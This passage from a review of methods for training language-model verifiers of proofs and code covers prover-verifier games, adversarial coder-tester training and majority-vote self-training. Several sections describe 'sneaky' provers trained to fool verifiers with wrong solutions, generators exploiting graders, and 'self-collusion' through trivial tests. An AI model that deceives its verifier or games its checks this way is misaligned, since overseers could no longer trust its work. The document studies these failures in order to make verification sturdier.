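- Vertical verification splits the proof into short chunks and directs one check at each.
- Progressive verification checks the whole proof first, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops once a check finds an error. Three levels need at most seven checks.

The progressive version worked best. On 300 human-graded solutions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rejected about 68% of the flawed ones with a single check and 84% with three levels of progressive checks, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

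Some of those lost acceptances were correct rejections. Huang and colleagues read cases where the verifier had rejected a solution that the graders had marked correct. Eight of the ten rejections by Google's Gemini 3 Pro and nine of the 20 by GPT-5 identified critical errors that the graders had missed, but 18 of the 20 by Qwen3-30B, a much weaker model, were unfounded. Pessimism therefore helps a verifier that rarely invents faults, but it can hurt one that often does unless something like meta-verification filters the complaints. The missed errors also mean that expert marks, including the ones DeepSeek started from, contain mistakes.

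Huang and colleagues also tried the method on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points when it answered directly, 17 when it revised its proofs after 12 repeated checks, and 22 with progressive checking. Repeated checking used ten times as many tokens as answering directly, and progressive checking used about 25% fewer tokens than repeated checking. Six problems are too few to measure the size of the gain.

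The strictest published test of unanimous voting comes from NVIDIA, in a project that borrowed much of DeepSeek's design. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model as verifiers on 300 proofs: the original model, one fine-tuned on worked examples, mostly of verification, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. A jury of three models from other companies provided the reference marks. The last column of the table is again the ratio between the two acceptance rates.

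| Verifier | Rule | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 77.2% | 31.6% | 2.4 |
| Trained to write proofs | 8 of 8 | 35.8% | 12.4% | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 8 of 8 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 6.9 |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 17 |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 40.6% | 17.0% | 2.4 |

Training a model only to write proofs made it a much stricter grader but barely improved its ability to tell correct proofs from wrong ones, since it also rejected most of the correct proofs. The fine-tuned model was better at telling them apart. The two trained versions worked well together because they made different mistakes, but allowing just two dissenting votes out of 16 eliminated the benefit. Moshkov and colleagues accepted a high rate of rejecting correct proofs because a rejected proof stays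 in the pool for revision, whereas a wrong proof that passes ends the search. The estimates are imprecise, since the 1.1% represents only two proofs.

One of those two was a serious failure. It relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion, yet all three versions gave it full marks in all 24 of their judgements, while the outside jury gave it 0. If each pass had a 20% chance of catching a wrong proof, one of the roughly 180 wrong proofs in the set might still get through 24 passes by chance. This single case therefore can't show whether these models were unable to detect the flaw or only found it hard to detect.

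### Who marked DeepSeek's results

*DeepSeekMath-V2* reports two kinds of results, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

| Test | Marked by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems | The system's own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | The system's own verifier | Marks rise as the generator revises its proofs |
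| IMO 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved (83.3%) |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, one in part (73.8%) |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the easier half, close to it on the harder half |

The in-house comparison favours DeepSeek's generator because only that model had been trained to score well with a verifier like the one used for scoring. The scoring also used a majority vote over eight analyses. If each analysis had a 20% chance of catching a flaw, a majority would catch it only about 1% of the time, so the marks are probably too high for every model.

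The generator made 32 separate attempts at each shortlist problem and revised each attempt up to seven times. The verifier gave higher marks to the proofs the generator rated highest than to its average proof. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the generator can judge its own work. But training had directly rewarded the generator for agreeing with the verifier, so the result shows that their ratings agree, not necessarily that they are accurate.

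The expert marks are much stronger evidence. The highest human score on the 2024 Putnam was 90, and the IMO and China Mathematical Olympiad scores were high enough for gold medals. DeepSeek's own experts did the marking, not the contests' official graders. For these contests the generator both wrote and graded proofs in a large search. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each one 64 times, then wrote up to 512 revised proofs per round for at most 16 rounds. The China and Putnam contests took place about a year before the system's release. The training problems came from contest pages, and DeepSeek doesn't mention checking them for overlap with the test contests.

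These marks also test the verifier indirectly. DeepSeek reports that its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that for the other problems the generator typically identified real faults in its own proofs. DeepSeek gives no count and doesn't rule out wrong proofs that passed every check. It reports no run with a frozen verifier, so the contest scores can't be used to measure how much retraining the verifier contributed.

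### What later systems kept from the loop

Systems from 2026 have reached similar scores with parts of DeepSeek's method, or without it. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses ready-made models without further training. Expert graders, who didn't know which system had written each proof, scored its proofs above those of the DeepSeekMath-V2 pipeline on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, so a system can reach that level without specially training a verifier.

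In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 as a fixed verifier to train SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter generator. The verifier scored each whole solution 1 or 0, even when the final answer could be checked. The researchers expected the generator to look for ways to confuse the verifier, so before scoring they replaced badly formatted or highly repetitive outputs with a fallback answer that could not earn a reward by accident. SU-01 scored 57.6% on IMO-ProofBench when it answered directly and 70.2% when it could check and revise its proofs. Its reinforcement learning took only 200 steps in total, which left little time for the fixed verifier to become outdated.

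In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 410,000 examples of writing proofs and 400,000 of checking them, all produced by a larger DeepSeek model. The trained model scored 35 of 42 points on IMO 2025. A former IMO gold medallist marked every problem except the second, which a language model marked because the solution's long coordinate calculation was too hard for a person to check.

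A smaller open model, QED-Nano, also learned to write proofs, and its researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to grade the finished ones. They read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the grader (*QED-Nano*, 2026). One proof, of the second problem from IMO 2025, had a grade far from the human judgement, but the researchers don't regard this as deliberate exploitation because other models often tried similar approaches to the problem.

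Moshkov and colleagues followed DeepSeek's reward most closely but dropped the self-assessment reward by setting the two weights to 1 and 0. They don't compare this with the original weights, so it's unclear whether the self-assessment reward helps. They used reinforcement learning to train only the generator, on 9,597 problems that the starting model had solved in one to three of four attempts. This left out problems too easy or too hard to learn from.

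The system entered IMO 2026 and received 30 points from the official graders, one more than the cutoff for gold. Four of its proofs got full marks, and its proofs of Problems 3 and 6 got one point each. Its verifier had estimated a total of about 32, and so had a jury of models from other companies. Both overestimates came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, which suggests that the verifier and the jury miss some of the same errors. When the search continued past the contest deadline, it found a new proof of Problem 6 that the verifier scored above the submitted one but still didn't accept. Independent mathematicians gave that proof four points out of seven.

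## What changes when the verifier and the generator are set against each other?

A generator trained only to produce right answers makes mistakes by accident, so its verifier rarely sees errors designed to fool it. Adversarial training supplies such errors by rewarding one model for the other's mistakes. The adversary that beat KataGo attacked a finished program, but the methods here make the attack part of training so that the verifier can learn from it.

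### Prover–verifier games

The idea comes from complexity theory, which studies proofs as a contest between a powerful but untrusted prover and a limited but trusted verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this contest into a training method for neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover, which plays the generator's role, is rewarded when the verifier says "yes", even if that answer is wrong. It therefore learns to help the verifier when the right answer is "yes" and to mislead it otherwise.

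A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. Anil and colleagues asked whether the game's equilibria, the states in which neither player gains by changing only its own strategy, have both properties. The answer depends on which player commits to a strategy first.

| Order of play | Is the verifier complete and sound at equilibrium? | What can go wrong |
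|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits first, before seeing the problem | Always | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the problem | Sometimes | The verifier ignores the prover, and neither gains by changing alone |
| Prover commits first, before seeing the problem | Not reliably | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| Verifier commits after seeing the problem | Not reliably | The verifier gives that problem's answer without learning to check |

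In one experiment, the verifier had to decide the colour of a small plus sign in an image but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, which the verifier could check. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it, but the verifier still rejected almost every false claim. A verifier trained with a prover that always argued for the truth accepted every false claim under the same attack.

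### Helpful and sneaky provers

OpenAI researchers applied the game to language models in 2024. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round had two phases:

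1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover then trained by reinforcement learning against that verifier. Its prompt told it to be either "helpful" and write convincing right solutions, or "sneaky" and write convincing wrong ones.

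Both models restarted from their original parameters in every round, so the verifier's memory of old tricks lay entirely in its training examples. The prover's reward depended on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the group:

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role} \\ -V' & V' > 0 \text{ and the answer does not fit the role} \\ -1 & V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

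A helpful prover earns 0.8 for a right solution that scores 0.8 above average and −0.8 for an equally convincing wrong one. A right solution that scores below average earns −1, so an unconvincing right solution can be penalized more than a convincing wrong one. In theory, any solution that fits the prover's role should earn more than any solution that doesn't, but a reward that followed the theory more closely worked worse. The researchers suspect that under that reward, provers in the two roles developed distinct writing styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

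With the reward above, the verifier became harder to fool. With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training steps before its wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all of these attackers after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 steps of each attack. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable by two of the attacks until round 4.

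The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds but reached only about 60%, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only to give right answers. The researchers call this gap a legibility tax. However, people could check the helpful prover's solutions more easily. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became slower and less accurate as the answers-only prover trained, because its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible. They improved from round to round on the helpful prover's solutions, and ended about as accurate as they had been on the original model's. They got worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors, but that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

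### After the OpenAI experiment

These results are two years old, and grade-school problems are much easier than the olympiad proofs that current verifiers grade. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter solver and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. They trained the solver for accuracy, froze it, and trained a "translator" to keep the solver's answer but rewrite the solution in a form the verifier could check. A sneaky translator received the right answer so that it could avoid it and argue for a wrong one.

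The solver alone was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single prover trained in the ordinary game was right on 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They ran only two rounds and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

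Newer models have faced deceptive provers without any adversarial training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the verifier. The verifier accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. It accepted 9.1% when the prover's instructions also said that the verifier was smaller and told the prover to keep up a convincing defence. These rates cover only two prompts, and a prover trained against this verifier might do much better.

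### RLAC: a critic that names the likeliest failure

A biography or a program can fail in so many ways that checking them all is impractical or impossible. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a critic to predict where an output is most likely to fail. The critic names one suspicious fact in a biography or proposes one test for a program. An external validator, such as a fact checker that uses Wikipedia, then checks whether the output fails at that point. If it does, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

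Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if output $a$ meets criterion $c$ for instruction $s$, and 0 otherwise. An output is fully correct only if its worst criterion still scores 1, so the generator $\pi_g$ and critic $\pi_c$ play

$$\max_{\pi_g}\,\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

One check per output would be enough if the critic were perfect, but an imperfect critic sometimes picks a correct fact to check, so an output that is wrong elsewhere gets rewarded.

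The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Average share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 77,000 |

RLAC's two-point lead over checking every fact is uncertain because the test covered only 50 people, but RLAC needed less than a fifth as many validator calls.

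Wu and colleagues also froze the critic in a run with a 4-billion-parameter generator. By the end, only about 19% of the facts the critic flagged as errors were actually false. This was hardly better than picking facts at random, since about 18% of all the generator's facts on the test topics were false. A critic that kept training was right about 40% of the time, also against a generator with an 18% error rate. The frozen critic's generator had a slightly higher share of correct facts, 82.5% against 81.7%, but it achieved this by writing fewer facts, 21.5 per biography instead of 26.4.

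The evidence from programming is weaker. The frozen critic's tests exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first and 33.9% three rounds later, while the updated critic stayed above 39%. But the generator trained with the frozen critic scored 92.1% on HumanEval and the one trained with the updated critic scored 93.3%, a difference of two out of 164 problems.

### Coders and test writers

In the software version of this contest, one role writes programs and the other writes tests that give an input and the expected output. Some systems with these roles don't set them against each other. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), for example, has one model write both and trains it on pairs in which the program passes the tests. This rewards agreement, even when the program and the tests agree because both misread the problem.

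Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, also use one model in both roles. Their system, CURE, rewards programs for passing tests already known to be correct. Its own tests earn a reward for separating right programs from wrong ones:

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail} & \text{if every right program passes} \\ -(\text{number of wrong programs that pass}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

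Suppose six of 16 programs are right. Under CURE's reward, a test that all six pass and seven of the ten wrong programs fail gets a reward of 7. A test that one right program fails and three wrong ones pass gets −3, and a trivial test that every program passes gets 0. When tests were rewarded only for passing the right programs, more wrong programs got through, with 42.2% passing a correct test compared with 36.5% under CURE's reward.

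Across five benchmarks, CURE raised the accuracy of two models' tests by an average of 37.8 points and the accuracy of their programs by 5.3. When the models used 16 of their own tests to choose among 16 programs, accuracy rose by 9.0 points. The test writer gets no reward for making the coder fail, so it is not a true opponent.

In UTRL, which *RM -RF* (2026) describes, it does. A test writer learns to catch a coder's bugs while the coder learns to pass the tests, and a 3-billion-parameter test writer trained this way reportedly outperformed GPT-4.1. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, use separate models too, and let the test writer read the program it is testing. On a question with no record of earlier failures, the coder's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the test writer's is

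$$R_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Valid} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\text{Pass})$$

where Valid is the share of its tests that are sound. If one model collected both rewards, the total would be $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Valid} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Pass}$, which is highest when every test is valid and the program passes them all. The easiest way to get there is to write trivial tests. Code-A1's developers call this self-collusion, though they didn't train a single model with access to its own code to see whether it happens.

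The table gives average accuracy on three programming benchmarks for models of three sizes.

| Source of the coder's reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 51.2% | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| Fixed, human-written tests | 56.2% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| One model writing code and tests | 55.9% | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Code-A1 | 57.0% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 beat training on the fixed tests by one point or less at every model size. Using two models did not help by itself, since the smallest coder's score fell to 55.0%, below that of the single model, when the test writer couldn't see the program. Continuing to train the two models against each other may not matter much either, because a new coder trained on a fixed set of tests from the finished test writer scored 56.8%.

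### Hard errors, but no source of truth

In each system, setting the two models against each other produces wrong answers, or ways of exposing them, that ordinary training would rarely produce. In Code-A1, one program for finding sets of three numbers that add up to zero passed the human-written tests even though it mishandled duplicates. The trained test writer learned to target the bug with inputs such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. When the verifier checks written solutions, a sneaky prover keeps supplying wrong answers even when the helpful prover makes few mistakes.

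Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to maximise the verifier's score, stopped when the prover's accuracy had collapsed, and trained the next verifier on its outputs. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, so assigning roles to the prover may not be necessary for this. However, a pilot study found no improvement in people's ability to check the solutions.

Something outside the contest decides which answers are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues used an answer key, RLAC used an external validator, CURE used tests known to be correct, and Code-A1 used a reference program that corrects the test writer's expected outputs. When Wu and colleagues replaced the RLAC validator's verdicts with random ones, the generator's share of correct facts fell from 61.9% before training to 60.7% after.

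### What the equilibrium guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues extended the 2021 theory to problems with many possible answers. If the verifier commits first and the game reaches equilibrium, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution that any prover could write. "Correct" means only that the final answer matches the key, so the guarantee doesn't cover the reasoning.

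The proof also assumes that the prover can write any solution, and that the verifier can distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones at equilibrium. A real verifier may be too weak to do this. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. The researchers suspect that such a small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, and so unable to discourage deception.

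A verifier as large as the prover failed differently. It didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover of the same size can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. The researchers caution that poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures.

Training may also never settle. The prover finds a trick, the verifier learns to reject it, and the prover moves to a new one, as KataGo's adversaries did, or returns to an old one that the verifier no longer rejects.

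Mixing in examples from every earlier round, as Kirchner and colleagues did, makes forgetting less likely. Kim and Lee do this too but double the weight with each new round, so examples of old tricks make up a shrinking share of the mixture. Code-A1 keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that the coder has failed, and removing it lowered the smallest coder's score by 1.2 points. But a test leaves the book once the coder passes it, so if the bug returns later, the test writer has to find it again.

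## Can a generator and a verifier improve each other without any labels?

Adversarial training still needs an answer key or some other outside source to decide which answers are wrong. Without one, a model can at least compare its own answers. If it tries a problem 64 times and answers 12 more often than any other number, then 12 is its best guess, and a training algorithm can treat it as correct.

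### Majority voting as a substitute for labels

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on the questions of several benchmarks without using the answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions it is later tested on. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions.

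Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy rose from 31.1% to 54.9% across three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its MATH-500 score rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, while its score on the science questions fell slightly. As with S2R, some of the overall gain probably came from starting with a model that had no instruction training, but two instruction-trained models also gained 8 and 11 points on average.

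On AIME 2024, the model's first votes picked the right answer for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose 10 of the 64 solutions share one wrong answer, two are right, and the other 52 are scattered over different wrong answers. The pseudo-label is wrong, but the 52 scattered solutions still correctly get a reward of 0, so 81% of the rewards are right.

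That percentage makes the training signal look better than it is. The ten solutions that earn a reward of 1 are all wrong, and GRPO gives the two correct solutions the same penalty as the solutions with scattered answers. On this question, the update makes the wrong answer more likely.

### The consensus trap

A model can also raise this reward by agreeing with itself more often, whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. The scattered answers then disappear, along with the rewards that were right by luck. If 56 of the 64 solutions in the example came to share the wrong answer and only six were scattered, 9% of the rewards would be right.

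Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL, reward accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80%, and the share of correct pseudo-labels stayed near 70%. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training on votes with training on true answers, using Qwen2.5-7B and AIME 2024. Agreement rose much faster with votes, without a matching rise in accuracy.

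*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of training on science questions with rewards based on majority votes, Qwen2.5-3B gave the final answer 0 to two unrelated problems and earned full reward for both. In one, its working had correctly found that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability $\rho$ and casts $m$ independent votes, the chance of a wrong majority satisfies

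$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) \le e^{-2m\gamma^2} \;\text{ if } \rho \ge \tfrac{1}{2}+\gamma, \qquad \Pr(\text{wrong}) \ge 1-e^{-2m\gamma^2} \;\text{ if } \rho \le \tfrac{1}{2}-\gamma$$

for any positive $\gamma$. On a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, going from 15 votes to 65 cuts the chance of a wrong majority from 21% to about 5%. On one that it gets right 40% of the time, the same change raises the chance from 79% to about 95%. The votes look equally decisive in both cases, which is why Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Such majorities are also much more common on hard questions, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

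### How CoVerRL works

Pan and colleagues try to escape the trap by having the model read its solutions as well as count them. CoVerRL uses one model as both generator and verifier, and handles each question in five steps:

1. The generator writes 32 solutions, and the most frequent answer becomes the draft label.
2. The verifier checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. If half or more of the checks reject it, CoVerRL drops the question from that round of training.
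3. For the questions that remain, the verifier also checks a solution with the rarest answer, the same number of times. It earns reward for accepting the majority answer and rejecting the rare one.
4. Whenever the verifier rejects a solution, the generator reads the criticism and writes six revisions, which earn reward if they match the majority answer.
5. A single GRPO update trains the model on the solutions, checks and revisions together.

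The equal numbers in step 3 are meant to stop the verifier from always giving the same verdict. When the researchers combined majority voting with an existing method that lacked this balance, the verifier began rejecting nearly everything, as RL Tango's first verifier did, and accuracy collapsed. That method also used PPO instead of GRPO, so the balance may not be the only reason CoVerRL avoided the collapse.

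These steps never train the verifier to reject a popular wrong answer, although catching such answers is its main purpose. CoVerRL drops the question if the verifier catches one, and otherwise uses the wrong answer as an example of a correct solution. All the examples of wrong solutions have rare answers, so the verifier could only learn to catch popular errors by generalizing from those.

Some skill carried over. In the first 50 steps with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the filter removed about 22% of the questions whose majority answer was wrong. By the end it removed nearly 50%, or about 40% where more than a fifth of the solutions shared the majority answer. It dropped only about 5% of the questions whose majority answer was right. If 70% of the draft labels are right, filtering at the final rates raises that to 82%. Pan and colleagues report about 88%, so the majority votes probably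 became more accurate too.

### What CoVerRL gained over voting alone

The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. "Final" accuracy is measured after the model checks its first answer and revises it if the check fails.

| Model | Untrained, first attempt | TTRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, first attempt | TTRL, final | CoVerRL, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 33.0% | 38.7% |
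| Llama 3.2, 3B | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 41.1% | 45.8% |

CoVerRL led by about 3 to 4 points on the first attempt and 5 to 6 points after revision. It also trained on 6 to 20% more samples per step. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the method at a time, again averaged over the four benchmarks for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

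| Version | First attempt | Final |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| TTRL, dropping questions with under 20% agreement | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| CoVerRL | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| CoVerRL, no training of the verifier | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| CoVerRL, verifier trained but not used as a filter | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| CoVerRL, no training on revisions | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| CoVerRL, TTRL's limit on update size | 34.4% | 34.7% |

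When its verifier was not trained, CoVerRL was hardly better than TTRL, which is good evidence that the verifier's training matters. But TTRL got about half of CoVerRL's first-attempt gain without any verifier, just by dropping questions on which the model's answers showed little agreement. This filter may not work for long, because its advantage in label accuracy faded as the model's answers came to agree on almost every question. The same problem could affect Li and colleagues' system, which relies on the vote when agreement is high.

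CoVerRL's standard version also lets each update raise an answer's probability further than TTRL does. CoVerRL lost more than half of its lead when it used TTRL's stricter limit. TTRL collapsed under the looser limit, so part of CoVerRL's advantage is that it stays stable under faster training.

### How accurate is the verifier?

Pan and colleagues report that the verifier's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 55.8% to 81.2% for the smallest model, from 57.0% to 77.2% for the Llama model and from 54.0% to 86.5% for the largest. They don't give a formula for this accuracy, but it is most likely the share of correct verdicts on the model's own first attempts. Results from the untrained Qwen models support that reading. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 3.8% of AIME 2024 problems with a verification accuracy of 11.7%, and 53.5% of MATH-500 problems with a verification accuracy of 55.8%. Accuracy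 would follow the solve rate like this if the verifier accepted almost everything.

Under that interpretation, the solve rates also give the score of a constant verdict, meaning the same verdict on every answer, as they did for RISE. Each cell of this table lists the trained verifier's accuracy, then that of the better constant verdict.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
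| Qwen3, 1.7B | 81.2% / 69.0% | 64.4% / 64.0% | 48.9% / 90.2% | 57.9% / 67.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 77.2% / 55.9% | 76.2% / 71.7% | 75.6% / 83.7% | 55.2% / 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86.5% / 76.8% | 70.9% / 52.4% | 58.8% / 85.4% | 58.4% / 63.8% |

The verifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant verdict on MATH-500, which resembles their training problems, but less accurate than one on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. RISE's verifiers had a similar pattern. A verifier that rejects everything is useless as a filter, so scoring below it doesn't prove that these verifiers have no skill. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 9.8% of the AIME problems at the first attempt. Even if its verifier accepted every right solution, its accuracy of 48.9% means that it also accepted 57% of the wrong ones, so at most 16% of the accepted answers were right.

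Pan and colleagues also tested the verifiers on solutions from RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge answers. Scores on its mathematics section rose by 10 to 11 points for all three models, to between 56.4% and 70.0%. This is better evidence of the verifiers' skill, because the generator's solve rate can't affect these scores.

### Where the new information comes from

Neither role receives new facts, so the gains must come from better use of what the model already knows. A vote combines many attempts, while a check uses more computation on one attempt and can expose a faulty step that voting would miss. The written reasoning seems essential. With the model's extended reasoning turned off, its checks shrank from over 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 training steps, and its verdicts became less accurate.

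If the model doesn't know enough to solve a problem, neither voting nor checking will help much. Zuo and colleagues found signs of this limit when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. It gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

The choice of negative examples adds a further risk, because a rare answer is not always wrong:

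- If the model makes a systematic mistake, the right answer may be in the minority, as *CoRE* (2026) describes. A hard problem that the model solves once in 32 attempts could supply the right answer as the negative example.
- Some questions have several valid answers, the case that *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses, and the rarest of them can be as good as the most common.
- Software that compares answers can fail to recognise an unusual format, as Cooper's developers found, so a right answer may count as a rare one.

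Even when a rare answer is wrong, it may be so badly wrong that rejecting it teaches the verifier little. Final accuracy was almost the same with a random minority answer (38.4%) as with the rarest one (38.7%). If all 32 solutions agree, there is no minority answer to use, so there should be fewer negative examples as the generator becomes more consistent.

### Sci-CoE: a few labels first

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model in two roles, and starts with a small labelled set to give both an initial standard of correctness. Its verifier, however, writes strategies for checking a scientific answer, such as recalculating it backwards or testing it against physical limits. A fixed outside judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, applies every strategy to every solution and returns pass or fail.

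The first stage uses 4,000 questions with known answers. A right solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A strategy that accepts every right solution scores the share of wrong solutions it rejects. If it rejects any right solution, its score is the negative of that share. Oddly, this means a strategy that rejects everything scores −1, while one that accepts only the wrong solutions scores 0.

The second stage uses 18,000 or 30,000 questions without answers. A solution's reward is the share of strategies it passes, and solutions that pass at least 80% of them count as right when scoring the strategies. Agreement alone would favour easy strategies that pass everything, so the researchers add two terms based on the strategies' wording. A separate model converts each strategy into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The full reward for strategy $j$ is

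$$r_j = r_{\text{con}} + 0.5\left(1-\frac{d_j}{\max_\ell d_\ell}\right) + \frac{0.5}{M-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}\big(1-\cos(\theta_j-\theta_{j'})\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{con}}$ is the first-stage reward, computed with high-agreement solutions in place of correct ones, and $M$ is the number of strategies. The second term is larger for strategies close to the average vector ($d_j$ is the distance from it), which discourages irrelevant ones. The third term rewards strategies that point in different directions, $\theta$, from the average after the vectors are flattened into two dimensions. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

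This geometric reward is only a rough measure of how varied the strategies are. Four strategies each score 1.33 on the sum in the third term, after dividing by $M-1$, whether they are spread evenly around a circle or two point in one direction and two in the opposite direction. The reward also doesn't measure whether a strategy is sound.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The second stage used 18,000 questions.

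| Training | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | UGPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 63.2% | 31.8% |
| Labelled stage only | 62.6% | 63.3% | 32.0% |
| Unlabelled stage only, agreement reward | 58.1% | 63.0% | 31.6% |
| Both stages, agreement reward | 63.1% | 63.3% | 32.1% |
| Both stages, geometric reward | 64.1% | 63.5% | 32.5% |
| Outside judge scores solutions without strategies | 58.1% | 63.0% | 31.3% |
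| Model applies its own strategies | 59.6% | 63.2% | 31.5% |

With 30,000 unlabelled questions, the full method reached 65.7%, 64.3% and 33.1%. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so its four-point rise is eight more correct answers, and the differences between the versions are mostly smaller. The verifier's own scores rose by a point or less on three tests of judging. Without the labelled stage, no version improved on the untrained model, and removing the outside judge also eliminated the gain. Sci-CoE needs far fewer labels than ordinary training, but it isn't evidence that a generator and a verifier can improve each other with no outside help.

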